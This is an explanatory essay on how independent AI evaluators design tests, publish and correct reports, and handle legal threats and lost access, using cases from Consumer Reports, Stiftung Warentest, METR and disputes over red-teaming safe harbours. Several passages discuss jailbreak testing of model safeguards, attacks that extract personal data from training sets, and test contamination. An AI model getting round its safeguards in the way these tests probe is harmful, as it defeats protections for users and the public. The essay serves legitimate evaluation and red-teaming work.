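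Consumer Reports shared its results with Apple, as it does with any manufacturer when it finds a significant problem. Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, said on Twitter that the company was working with the testers, according to Notebookcheck's *Consumer Reports reverses opinion on Macbook Pros after retests*. Together they traced the problem to a bug in Safari, Apple's web browser. HotHardware's *Consumer Reports Now Recommends MacBook Pro After Apple Fixes macOS Safari Bug* says that the bug was in a developer setting that stops Safari from storing web pages, and that Consumer Reports had turned this setting on for its tests.

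Both sides had a reasonable case. Few ordinary users would turn on a developer setting, so the results may not have reflected their experience. But the bug was Apple's, and a tester that opens the same pages repeatedly has good reason to turn the setting on, because otherwise the browser can load stored copies and do less work than it would on new pages.

Apple fixed the bug on 9 January 2017, and Consumer Reports repeated its tests with the same procedure. The three models now averaged 15.75, 18.75 and 17.25 hours, and Consumer Reports recommended all of them. Because only the software had changed, the retest showed that the bug had caused the bad results. It didn't settle whether the developer setting was a fair way to test, but the answer no longer affected the rating once the bug was fixed.

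Consumer Reports made one questionable decision when it tested an early version of the update, which most owners wouldn't receive for several weeks. Until then, its recommendation described a better laptop than most of them had. An AI evaluator in the same position should wait until the fix reaches ordinary customers, or label the new score as provisional.

### A procedure for AI evaluators

AI evaluators can combine these practices, though developers and evaluators could abuse every step.

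The evaluator should begin by writing a protocol that states its claim, the harnesses and their versions, the budget, the number of attempts and what will count as cheating. If it can't publish the protocol yet, it can give a dated copy to an outsider. Evaluators can abuse this step by writing a protocol so vague that almost any analysis fits it. Sticking to a detailed protocol can also cause problems if a task turns out to be broken. The evaluator should then repair the task and publish the results with and without the repair.

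The evaluator should then send the draft protocol, without the tasks, to every developer in the comparison and give them two weeks to object. Because developers may ask for conditions that suit their own models, or send dozens of objections to cause delay, the evaluator can limit each developer to five objections and publish its answers. Since no developer is likely to complain that a test is too easy, the evaluator should also invite a critic with no stake in the outcome. It should still investigate factual errors that developers report after the deadline, but it can ignore late requests for a different method.

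When two methods are defensible, the evaluator should report both results and explain what each method measures. Developers will probably quote the better score, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator should name both methods in the protocol, because otherwise it could try ten methods and publish the two least flattering results.

The protocol should also specify what would justify a retest, such as a confirmed fault in the test or a fix that the developer has released to all its customers. A bad score alone is not enough, because a retest can raise it by luck. If a model's true success rate is 60% on a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and keeping the better of two runs adds nearly 3 points on average, even if the model hasn't changed. The evaluator should publish both results, offer retests to all developers on the same terms, and include some new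 tasks in case the developer trained the model on the old ones. The evaluator could also abuse its power over retests by setting conditions that no developer can meet.

The evaluator and developer should agree before the test on a referee who can read the logs and has no financial tie to either side. The referee can decide whether a run went wrong and whether the results support the evaluator's claim, but shouldn't choose between two defensible methods, since that would only replace the evaluator's preference with the referee's. A developer could reject every candidate, so the evaluator might offer three names and let the developer strike out one. The developer could also use the referee to delay an unwelcome report, so the protocol should set a date for the decision. If the referee misses it, the evaluator should publish anyway and mark the result as disputed.

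## Publishing a report others can check, and correcting it

Almost everyone who relies on a finding will see only the published report, although a referee can read the logs if the test is disputed. The report should let readers judge the finding themselves. The evaluator has to keep the report accurate when someone finds a mistake or the developer changes the model.

### What to put in the report

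An outsider first needs to know exactly what the evaluator tested: the model version, the host, the settings, the dates, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The report should also describe what access the evaluator had and for how long, the harness, the token and attempt budgets, and the grading method. If another model graded the answers, the evaluator should state how often that model's grades matched those of human graders on a sample.

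Evaluators should report a margin of error with their scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

Sample tasks and transcripts help readers understand what a score means. A transcript of a failed attempt can show whether the model lacked the skill, misread the instructions or refused. The evaluator should pick these samples at random from both successes and failures, as it should with the examples it sends to the developer.

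The report should also explain the main limits of the test and what result would have led the evaluator to a different conclusion. It should list the evaluator's funders and other interests, and describe the developer's part in the work: who proposed the questions, who supplied the model, who read the draft and what changed afterwards. Any statement about redactions should appear alongside these disclosures.

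### Three templates

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers to propose a template for any audit of an AI system. Under it, evaluators justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. They also report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

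*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement for half a point and a stricter one for a full point. For example, a report gets half a point for printing one sample question with an answer, and a full point if it also explains whether the question is typical. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that readers would have to find in another paper. Some of its authors work at METR and SecureBio, which also produce evaluations.

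The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, is mostly about running automated tests. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions and the exact version of the code. It has no section on reporting and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. The Canadian post covers some of this and, unlike the network's guidance, tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

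| Template | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The evaluator's identity, access and pay, and when a finding expires | Refers readers to other guides for details of method |
| STREAM | Sample questions, human comparison scores and results that would change the conclusion | Has no question about who paid the evaluator |
| NAAIMES guidance | Settings, logs and version numbers | Has no reporting checklist |

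The templates fit together well. An evaluator could use Audit Cards for the opening pages, STREAM for the description of each test, and the NAAIMES guidance for the records it keeps. It should add an entry for what the developer asked it to change, since the closest item in STREAM is a question about notable disagreements over the results.

### How published reports score

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against their template, giving each part 0, 1 or 2. They judged how much a report disclosed, not whether the evaluation was good. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on describing what was tested (1.25) and on limitations (1.30), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

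Only three reports earned a point for selection and pay, all of them papers by developers about their own models. Every report in the sample from the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got zero. METR has since improved, adding notes on independence and free model use to its later reports. Still, the scores show that an independent evaluator can give readers little evidence of its independence.

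Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the developers' own reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, eight of them fully, and seven were met by none. No report printed a sample question, described the elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

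One of their examples shows why these details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, ran its harder version, which requires a model to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader would need to know about the harder one to suspect that OpenAI's version had become too easy to separate the two models.

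*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more results in much less depth, drawing on about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The true figure could be lower, because some of these settings may appear in a paper but not in the leaderboard or database the researchers used. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers recorded none.

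98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. In the 181 cases where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric, just over half differed by more than 5%. The researchers didn't allow for chance, which may explain some of these differences. But readers usually can't work out why two scores differ, because the settings are missing.

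### Secret tests and open results

An evaluator that publishes all its tasks may ruin them, because developers may train later models on them. Evaluators sometimes put a "canary string", a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data, but this works only if developers do so. ISED points out that a developer can also use published tasks to generate similar ones for training. Holding back a few tasks therefore gives little protection, and the evaluator may have to keep most of them secret. Other material, such as correct answers to questions about weapons, is too dangerous to publish.

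Some sensitive test material can be published if the dangerous details are redacted. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires, and they learn from a note that the question is slightly harder than average. If a whole description is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw.

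The value of a second body's statement about a report depends on what that body did. Reading a description of the test is a much weaker check than rerunning it. The second body should publish which files it read, which runs it repeated and whether it got the same results. Otherwise readers may mistake a brief look for a replication.

Governments can also keep a whole set of questions secret from every developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This protects the questions, but outsiders have to rely on the institute to judge whether the questions are good.

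Releasing some tasks and keeping the rest private can help an evaluator detect leaks, because a model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on the private ones. METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, and found that most changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7.

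METR doubted that memorisation explained why Opus 4.6 did worse without the public tasks, though it looks that way. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of those tasks. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks about improving AI software, and Opus 4.6 does unusually well on that kind of work elsewhere. Removing the public tasks therefore also removed the ones that best suited the model. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by choosing the public tasks at random from each type. A large gap between public and private scores would then be much better evidence of a leak.

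Evaluators can also publish detailed results without publishing the tasks. METR releases its analysis code and data, which has let outsiders test its best-known claim, that the time horizon of AI models doubles every few months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's assumption that it knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

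Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted the data equally well, although they lead to very different forecasts. Its author added newer data after hearing from Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper. Neither critic needed to see a secret task, but ErnestScribbler asked METR for more data to check whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

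### The infant car seats

In early January 2007, Consumer Reports published crash tests of twelve infant car seats and reported that most had failed, some by coming off their bases. It said its side-impact test represented a crash at 38 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, examined the test data and concluded that the conditions matched a car being struck at more than 70. When the regulator tested the seats at the intended speed, they stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article on 18 January.

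The speed of a struck car is easy to confuse with the speed of the car that hit it. If a moving car hits a stationary one of the same weight and they move off together, the struck car reaches only half the speed at which the other car was travelling. A laboratory that accelerates a seat to 38 miles per hour is therefore simulating a collision with a car travelling at about 76 miles per hour.

Consumer Reports asked outside experts to find out what had happened and published an explanation in March. It described several misjudgements, including a misunderstanding between the magazine and the laboratory it had hired. Consumer Reports promised to consult more outside experts when designing complicated tests and to look harder at surprising results before publishing them. The seats had already passed a federal test, so such widespread failure should have prompted more checks. The mistake could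 have caused serious harm, since the regulator worried that frightened parents might stop using car seats.

The laboratory had measured a real event, but the magazine had described it wrongly. An AI evaluator could easily do the same. Suppose an attack on a model's safeguards works 2% of the time. If the evaluator's harness tries the attack 10 times on each request, it should succeed on about 18% of requests. If the harness actually makes 100 tries while the evaluator believes it makes 10, the figure is about 87%, and the evaluator will report that an attacker can reach that rate with only 10 tries. The evaluator would find the mistake by reading a few complete logs, and an outsider could find it too if the evaluator released them.

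Consumer Reports was right to withdraw its article before it fully understood the mistake. Once an evaluator has good evidence that an error could reverse its conclusion, it should withdraw the conclusion immediately and investigate afterwards. A smaller error needs only a correction. The evaluator should publicize either notice as widely as the original finding, because a note at the bottom of a web page won't reach people who read the headline.

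### Tesla's brakes

A correct finding can become outdated when the product changes. In May 2018, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3, partly because it needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, about seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. The testers got a similar result with a second car, borrowed from its owner. Tesla replied that its own tests had averaged 133 feet.

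Within days, Tesla sent out a software update that changed the anti-lock brakes. Consumer Reports tested its car again, measured a stopping distance of 133 feet, 19 feet shorter than before, and recommended the Model 3. The magazine had no reason to withdraw its first figure, which was correct for the car before the update.

AI evaluators should treat a changed model the same way, attaching each result to a version and keeping the old result available. New tasks matter more when retesting AI, because a developer that knows the tasks may be able to raise a model's score without making it more capable, while a carmaker that knows how a magazine measures braking will normally still have to build a car that brakes better.

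Updates can also make a product worse, and the company is unlikely to ask for a retest when that happens, so the evaluator should run some checks on its own schedule.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR has had to update its test as well as its results. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which had 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

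METR then tested older models again and published the two sets of estimates side by side:

| Model | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

METR's new estimates generally fell within the original confidence intervals, but progress looked faster because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR said this was probably because the new tasks had a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software and found that the switch explained only a small part of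 the change.

A reader who mixed the two sets could badly misjudge how models compare. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. Comparing the new figure for Opus 4.5 with the old one for GPT-5 would make the ratio appear to be 2.3.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the rest, some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend, a few would have needed major changes to the harness, and others were no longer available to the public. An evaluator usually can't retest a model after its developer withdraws it, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

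In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its formula for the chance that a model completes a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software included a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made the curves slightly too flat. Suppose the data clearly show that a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to test it on. The formula then gives a time horizon of 16 hours if β is 1, and 18.7 hours if β is 0.9.

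The correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR recorded it in a dated list of changes on its results page, in a single sentence with no figures. On 20 March, METR published a longer explanation, which also covered choices that weren't mistakes but could have changed the results. For instance, using other reasonable curves lowered recent time horizons by up to 35%. Publishing this gave critics more material, but also made it harder for them to claim that METR had hidden its doubts.

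### Versions, expiry dates and corrections

An evaluator needs separate version numbers for its test and its report, in addition to the developer's number for the model. NAAIMES recommends a three-part number for tests, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the evaluator redesigns the test, the second when it adds or adjusts something, and the third when it fixes a bug. These numbers can mislead readers about how much the results changed. Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's estimate by more than half, although its number suggests a small revision. The evaluator should run a few models on both versions and publish the difference.

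The report should also state when its findings expire. Staufer and colleagues suggest conditions for expiry, such as substantial further training, a change to the system's components or a new use for the model. Developers don't announce every change, so the evaluator should also add an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test. The evaluator can extend this date if a short retest gives similar results. After a finding expires, the report should stay online with a notice at the top, because people may still use the old version of the system or want to compare it with the new one.

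Each entry in the public list of corrections should give:

- the date, what was wrong and who found it;
- the old and new figures for every model affected;
- whether any conclusion changed.

The evaluator should keep earlier versions of the report available so readers can check that the list of corrections is complete. It should also correct errors that nobody has complained about, including those that favoured the developer.

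An evaluator that saves a model's answers can correct some errors even after the model is no longer available. If the grading was faulty, the evaluator can grade the saved answers again. If the task itself was faulty, the saved answers may be useless, and the evaluator should withdraw the result if it can no longer run the model.

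## When a developer threatens legal action or withdraws access

A developer that can't get a finding changed may try to punish the evaluator. It can sue over the report's claims or over how the evaluator collected the data, or close the evaluator's accounts for breaking its terms of service. It can also stop cooperating, and it needs no legal grounds to do so because evaluators generally have no right to test an unreleased model.

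A legal threat can stop an evaluation even if the developer would lose in court, because a small evaluator may not be able to afford a defense. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, an experienced AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. Another speaker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that real examples of research stopped by legal fears would help argue for better laws. Such examples are hard to collect because people who abandon a study seldom announce it.

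Manufacturers have been suing product testers for half a century, and the court records show which habits protected the testers and which caused trouble.

### Bose and the wandering violin

In May 1970, Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901, an unusual loudspeaker system. The magazine wrote that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room" and advised buyers to listen for themselves. When its publisher, Consumers Union, refused to print a retraction, Bose sued for product disparagement. This legal claim covers false statements that damage a product's reputation.

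After a 19-day trial, the judge sided with the magazine on most points but found the phrase "about the room" false. The instruments did seem to grow, and they did seem to move, but only back and forth along the wall between the speakers. Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had supervised the test, testified that he had meant movement along the wall. The judge didn't believe him, concluded that he had known the phrase was wrong, and ruled for Bose.

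The trial judge had treated Bose as a public figure, so the company needed clear and convincing evidence of "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An appeal court found no such evidence, and in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc.* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, with three of the nine justices dissenting. Seligson's poor defence of the phrase in court didn't prove that he had noticed the mistake while writing.

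The case therefore depended on what the tester knew, and an honest mistake was not enough to make Consumers Union liable. This protection may not cover every product review. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that the Supreme Court never directly decided whether the standard applies to product reviews, because Bose hadn't contested its use on appeal.

Consumers Union won the lawsuit fourteen years after it published the review. Seligson's first internal report had said "around the room", and nothing showed that the editors knew the phrase was inaccurate. An AI evaluator can reduce this risk by having someone who has read the logs check every sentence about a model's behaviour. If an agent opened a file containing a password but did nothing with the password, the report shouldn't say that the agent stole it.

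### Suzuki and the changed course

Consumers Union came closer to losing in its dispute with Suzuki over the Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle. In 1988 it rated the car "Not Acceptable" and reported that it "easily rolls over in turns". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims*, Consumer Reports later used the result in several special issues and fund-raising drives. Suzuki didn't sue until 1996, after the rating had appeared again in the magazine's 60th anniversary issue.

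Suzuki accused the testers of rigging the test. The testers' drivers had repeatedly taken the Samurai through the usual course without tipping it, and the staff later changed the course. Consumers Union replied that another employee had tipped the car on the original course and that the new course reproduced what had happened. Suzuki also had testimony that a senior editor had said he would find someone to roll the car if the testers couldn't.

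Judge Alicemarie Stotler dismissed the case without a trial. According to a Consumers Union statement carried by The Auto Channel (2003), she held that the group's disagreement with the government about how to test for rollovers wasn't evidence of wrongdoing. On appeal, Judge Tashima's majority sent the case to a jury over Judge Ferguson's dissent. The majority wrote that Stotler "did not give adequate credit to ... evidence of test-rigging", according to Suzuki's statement, also carried by The Auto Channel (2003).

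Consumers Union asked for a rehearing and lost by 12 votes to 11. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* (2003) reported that the jury could also consider whether the publisher had hoped to benefit financially from the story.

Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004 before a jury heard the case, which left Suzuki's accusation of rigging undecided. In the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*, Consumers Union's president, Jim Guest, said that the organization had retracted nothing, paid nothing, and never lost a product-defamation case in its 68 years. Consumers Union's note above its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* adds that Suzuki can't file the case again.

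An evaluator can honestly change a test until the product fails. People who attack a model's safeguards routinely do this, because criminals would too. But the report is misleading if it presents the failure as the result of an ordinary test. An evaluator that needed 400 attempts and two new harnesses should report those numbers and avoid the word "easily". It should also keep the failed attempts and a dated reason for each change. It would be wise not to use one company's bad result to ask for donations, since a lawyer could present the fundraising as a motive for exaggerating.

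### What German courts expect of a tester

In November 1969, Stiftung Warentest published a comparison of ski safety bindings. A leading manufacturer sued, arguing that there were no settled scientific principles for judging bindings and that the foundation had departed from its original test programme. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim on 9 December 1975 and set out a standard that German courts still apply. *Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests* (2023), a judgment from the Munich regional court LG München I, restates it. The test must be neutral, expert and honestly aimed at accuracy, and the method and conclusions must be defensible, but the result doesn't have to be correct.

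This gives testers a lot of freedom. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed in 1987 that the foundation may hold products to stricter requirements than official German standards do. BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a 2011 guide, told manufacturers that suing over a test that met the requirements had virtually no chance of success. Up to then, no court had issued a final order making the foundation pay damages. The guide also listed limits on testers, who may not deliberately misjudge a product, deliberately choose a one-sided set of products to compare, or publish abuse in place of criticism.

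The Munich judgment shows how the legal standard works. The foundation's magazine had failed a bicycle carrier after it flew off the tow bar in a simulated crash at 30 kilometres per hour, almost twice the speed in the official standard. The manufacturer argued that the testers should have built a replica of a car's rear. It also complained that they had clamped the carrier on with a force of 434 newtons when its manual required 461, and that the deceleration was 30% above the planned value. The court replied that the official standard set only minimum requirements and didn't demand a replica, that the 434 figure didn't come from the crash test, and that all the carriers had faced similar conditions.

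The manufacturer had also attended a meeting about the draft test programme and received the final version without objecting to the method. LG München I held that this silence alone ruled out its complaint about the missing replica. The court treated the consultation as strong evidence that the method was defensible, because if it were not, serious objections would probably have come up. The ruling is good legal support, at least in Germany, for showing AI developers a test protocol before the test begins.

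The foundation's records were weaker than its procedure. The crash laboratory hadn't written down the clamping force, so the judges relied on testimony. A second witness, who had run the driving tests, said he had written down the correct force but didn't have the note with him. The judges believed both men. An AI evaluator can log its settings automatically, so it shouldn't have to depend on anyone's memory.

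Stiftung Warentest lost a court case after giving Ritter Sport's whole hazelnut chocolate bar a failing grade in late November 2013. The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation believed that one flavouring, piperonal, was synthetic. A Munich court quickly barred the claim. The court accepted that the foundation had broad discretion in its assessments but found that the facts didn't justify the foundation's statements, according to Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that represented Ritter. On appeal, a higher court objected that the foundation hadn't substantiated its claim to have detected synthetic piperonal, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Ritter SPORT successfully defends appeal brought by Stiftung Warentest*. Symrise, which supplied the flavouring, dates that ruling to 9 September 2014.

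A spokeswoman for the foundation told Just Food that no court had yet asked Ritter to prove that its piperonal was natural. Symrise had bought the piperonal from a company it didn't name. But the foundation had claimed to know how the piperonal was made, so it had to support that claim. An AI evaluator takes the same risk if it sees a suspiciously high score and writes that the developer trained on the test. It can safely report the score, describe the evidence of a leak and ask the developer for an explanation.

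In December 2014, the foundation lost another case over a factual claim. It had put a company on a list of dubious investments and wrongly stated that prosecutors were investigating the people responsible. According to LHR, the company's law firm, the Munich appeal court issued a temporary injunction. Judges gave the foundation much less room to make a specific accusation it couldn't support than they had given it to choose its own crash test.

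A ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt has made publishing product ratings legally riskier. Euro Security's trade commentary *When tests become a matter of market power* (23 April 2026) describes the case. In 2020 a product-testing foundation rated a smoke alarm made by Pyrexx "poor". It withdrew the rating years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the alarm at a disadvantage. The court held that the foundation was liable in principle for its own misconduct, but not for mistakes by outside laboratories.

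According to MTR Legal's *Compensation for Incorrect Review Publication*, the Frankfurt court required a test method to be understandable, appropriate and free of errors. Taken literally, "free of errors" would be much stricter than the 1975 standard, which allows for honest mistakes, but the phrase comes from a law firm's summary and may overstate the change. The limit on liability also does little to protect AI evaluators that run their own tests, since they have no outside laboratory to share the blame. The case gives them another reason to withdraw a doubtful result quickly, because a manufacturer's losses can grow for as long as the rating stays up.

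### Contracts that forbid testing

A company can avoid arguing about whether a finding is true if its contract prohibits the test. Database companies have done this since the 1980s. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle later added a licence term forbidding customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other companies copied it. Engineers call this a DeWitt clause. To protect themselves, some academic researchers give commercial databases names such as "System X" in their papers, but this makes the results nearly useless to buyers.

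Contract clauses that bar customers from publishing test results without permission, known as DeWitt clauses, aren't always enforceable. In 2003, New York's attorney general won a court order that stopped the security-software company Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its permission to publish reviews or test results. The court found the wording deceptive. However, few evaluators can count on a government to bring a case for them. CrowdStrike relied partly on contract terms when it tried to stop NSS Labs, a tester of security products, from publishing results in 2017. Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021 and lets competitors publish benchmarks of its products if they allow the same in return.

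AI evaluators already face similar terms, such as the ban on benchmarking that kept Stenstrom and colleagues from naming one host. More often, the obstacle is a rule written for another purpose. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without its permission. Both rules are reasonable for ordinary customers, but evaluators test safeguards by trying to get around them.

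OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. This is meant to stop rivals from copying a model cheaply, but a broad ban on competing products could also cover evaluators' work. Suppose an evaluator trains a small model on Claude's answers to grade later tests, then sells the grader. Anthropic might consider this research or a competing product, so the evaluator should get a written answer before publishing results unfavorable to Claude.

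Developers can enforce their terms of service and still allow testing. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, including the ban on building competing products. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. An independent evaluator could reasonably ask for the same exception in writing.

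### X Corp. and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies social media, published reports claiming that hate speech was flourishing on X, formerly Twitter. X sued the center in July 2023, claiming that it had broken X's terms of service by automatically collecting posts, and had used somebody else's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. Because X didn't sue for defamation, it didn't have to show that anything in the reports was false. X sought compensation for the tens of millions of dollars in advertising it said it had lost.

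Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X mainly struggled to link its financial losses to the alleged breach. Collecting the posts hadn't damaged X's computers. Advertisers had left because of what they read, and X couldn't avoid the harder task of proving defamation by suing for those losses under contract law. A California law also helped the center by letting defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits that target speech on public issues, and recover their legal costs if they succeed.

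X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that had revived Suzuki's case. Whatever happens on appeal, Breyer's ruling doesn't give testers permission to ignore terms of service. A different company might be able to show that automated requests had overloaded its servers, and a judge in a state without an anti-SLAPP law might let an expensive case run longer. An evaluator is safer if it uses its own account, stays within request limits and keeps a copy of the terms that applied on the day of the test. It should never borrow a login, because that gives the company a complaint unrelated to the finding.

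### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI developers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test a developer's systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close their accounts for such tests. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

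The second commitment matters because companies ban accounts far more readily than they sue. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account and others he opened to continue the work. Safety filters can also suspend a tester's account automatically, because a request that tests a safeguard looks just like one from a criminal.

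The researchers didn't want developers to choose who qualified, because a company could favour testers who were likely to judge it kindly. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve testers and take responsibility for their conduct. If a developer suspended anyone else, it would explain why and offer an appeal. An appeal is a weaker protection, because a tester may lose weeks of access while waiting for an answer.

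Security researchers already had some protection from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge researchers acting in good faith. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the system's owner. It applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

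| Protection | Federal hacking charge | Developer's lawsuit | Closed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Yes, for security research | No | No |
| Legal safe harbour | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Technical safe harbour | No | No | Yes |

Even the first row has a gap for AI. At the workshop Stanford HAI described, Geiger said that existing legal protections cover security testing but should also explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination, toxic language and other harmful output. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt such research from the law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that most of the researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as companies' terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change.

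*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, supported safe harbours for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The law California passed later that year protects employees who report dangers but has no safe harbour for outside testers.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic has a safe harbour for people who follow its disclosure rules, though its dispute with Cathedral showed that a developer and a tester can disagree about whether the tester followed them. Google pays for reports of security flaws in its AI products, but in 2025 it left jailbreaks out of its reward programme and asked people to report harmful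 content through the product. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice therefore still has less protection than someone looking for security flaws in its servers.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that criminals will pose as researchers. A person asking a model how to make a nerve agent might be testing its safeguards or planning a murder, and the request looks the same to the developer in either case. Checking credentials is also difficult. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that there were no clear frameworks showing which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which subjects.

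Supporters of a safe harbour usually argue that criminals will try to misuse a model with or without one. This is a good defence of a promise not to sue, because anyone who acts in bad faith loses the protection and the developer can still sue them. It is a weaker defence of accounts protected from bans, since a ban is one of the developer's main ways of stopping an attack in progress, and a criminal could steal or buy a protected account. The legal promise should therefore be open to everyone, while testers who want a protected account should prove their identity and accept limits on dangerous subjects. The developer could still pause an account in an emergency, provided someone outside the company reviewed the decision within a few days.

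Privacy is a more serious objection when a test reaches other people's information. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop about attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data. A developer can fairly require testers to stop once they have shown that the problem exists, collect no more names than they need, and delete what they collected after the developer confirms the flaw. It shouldn't be able to cite privacy to stop tests that involve only the evaluator's own conversations.

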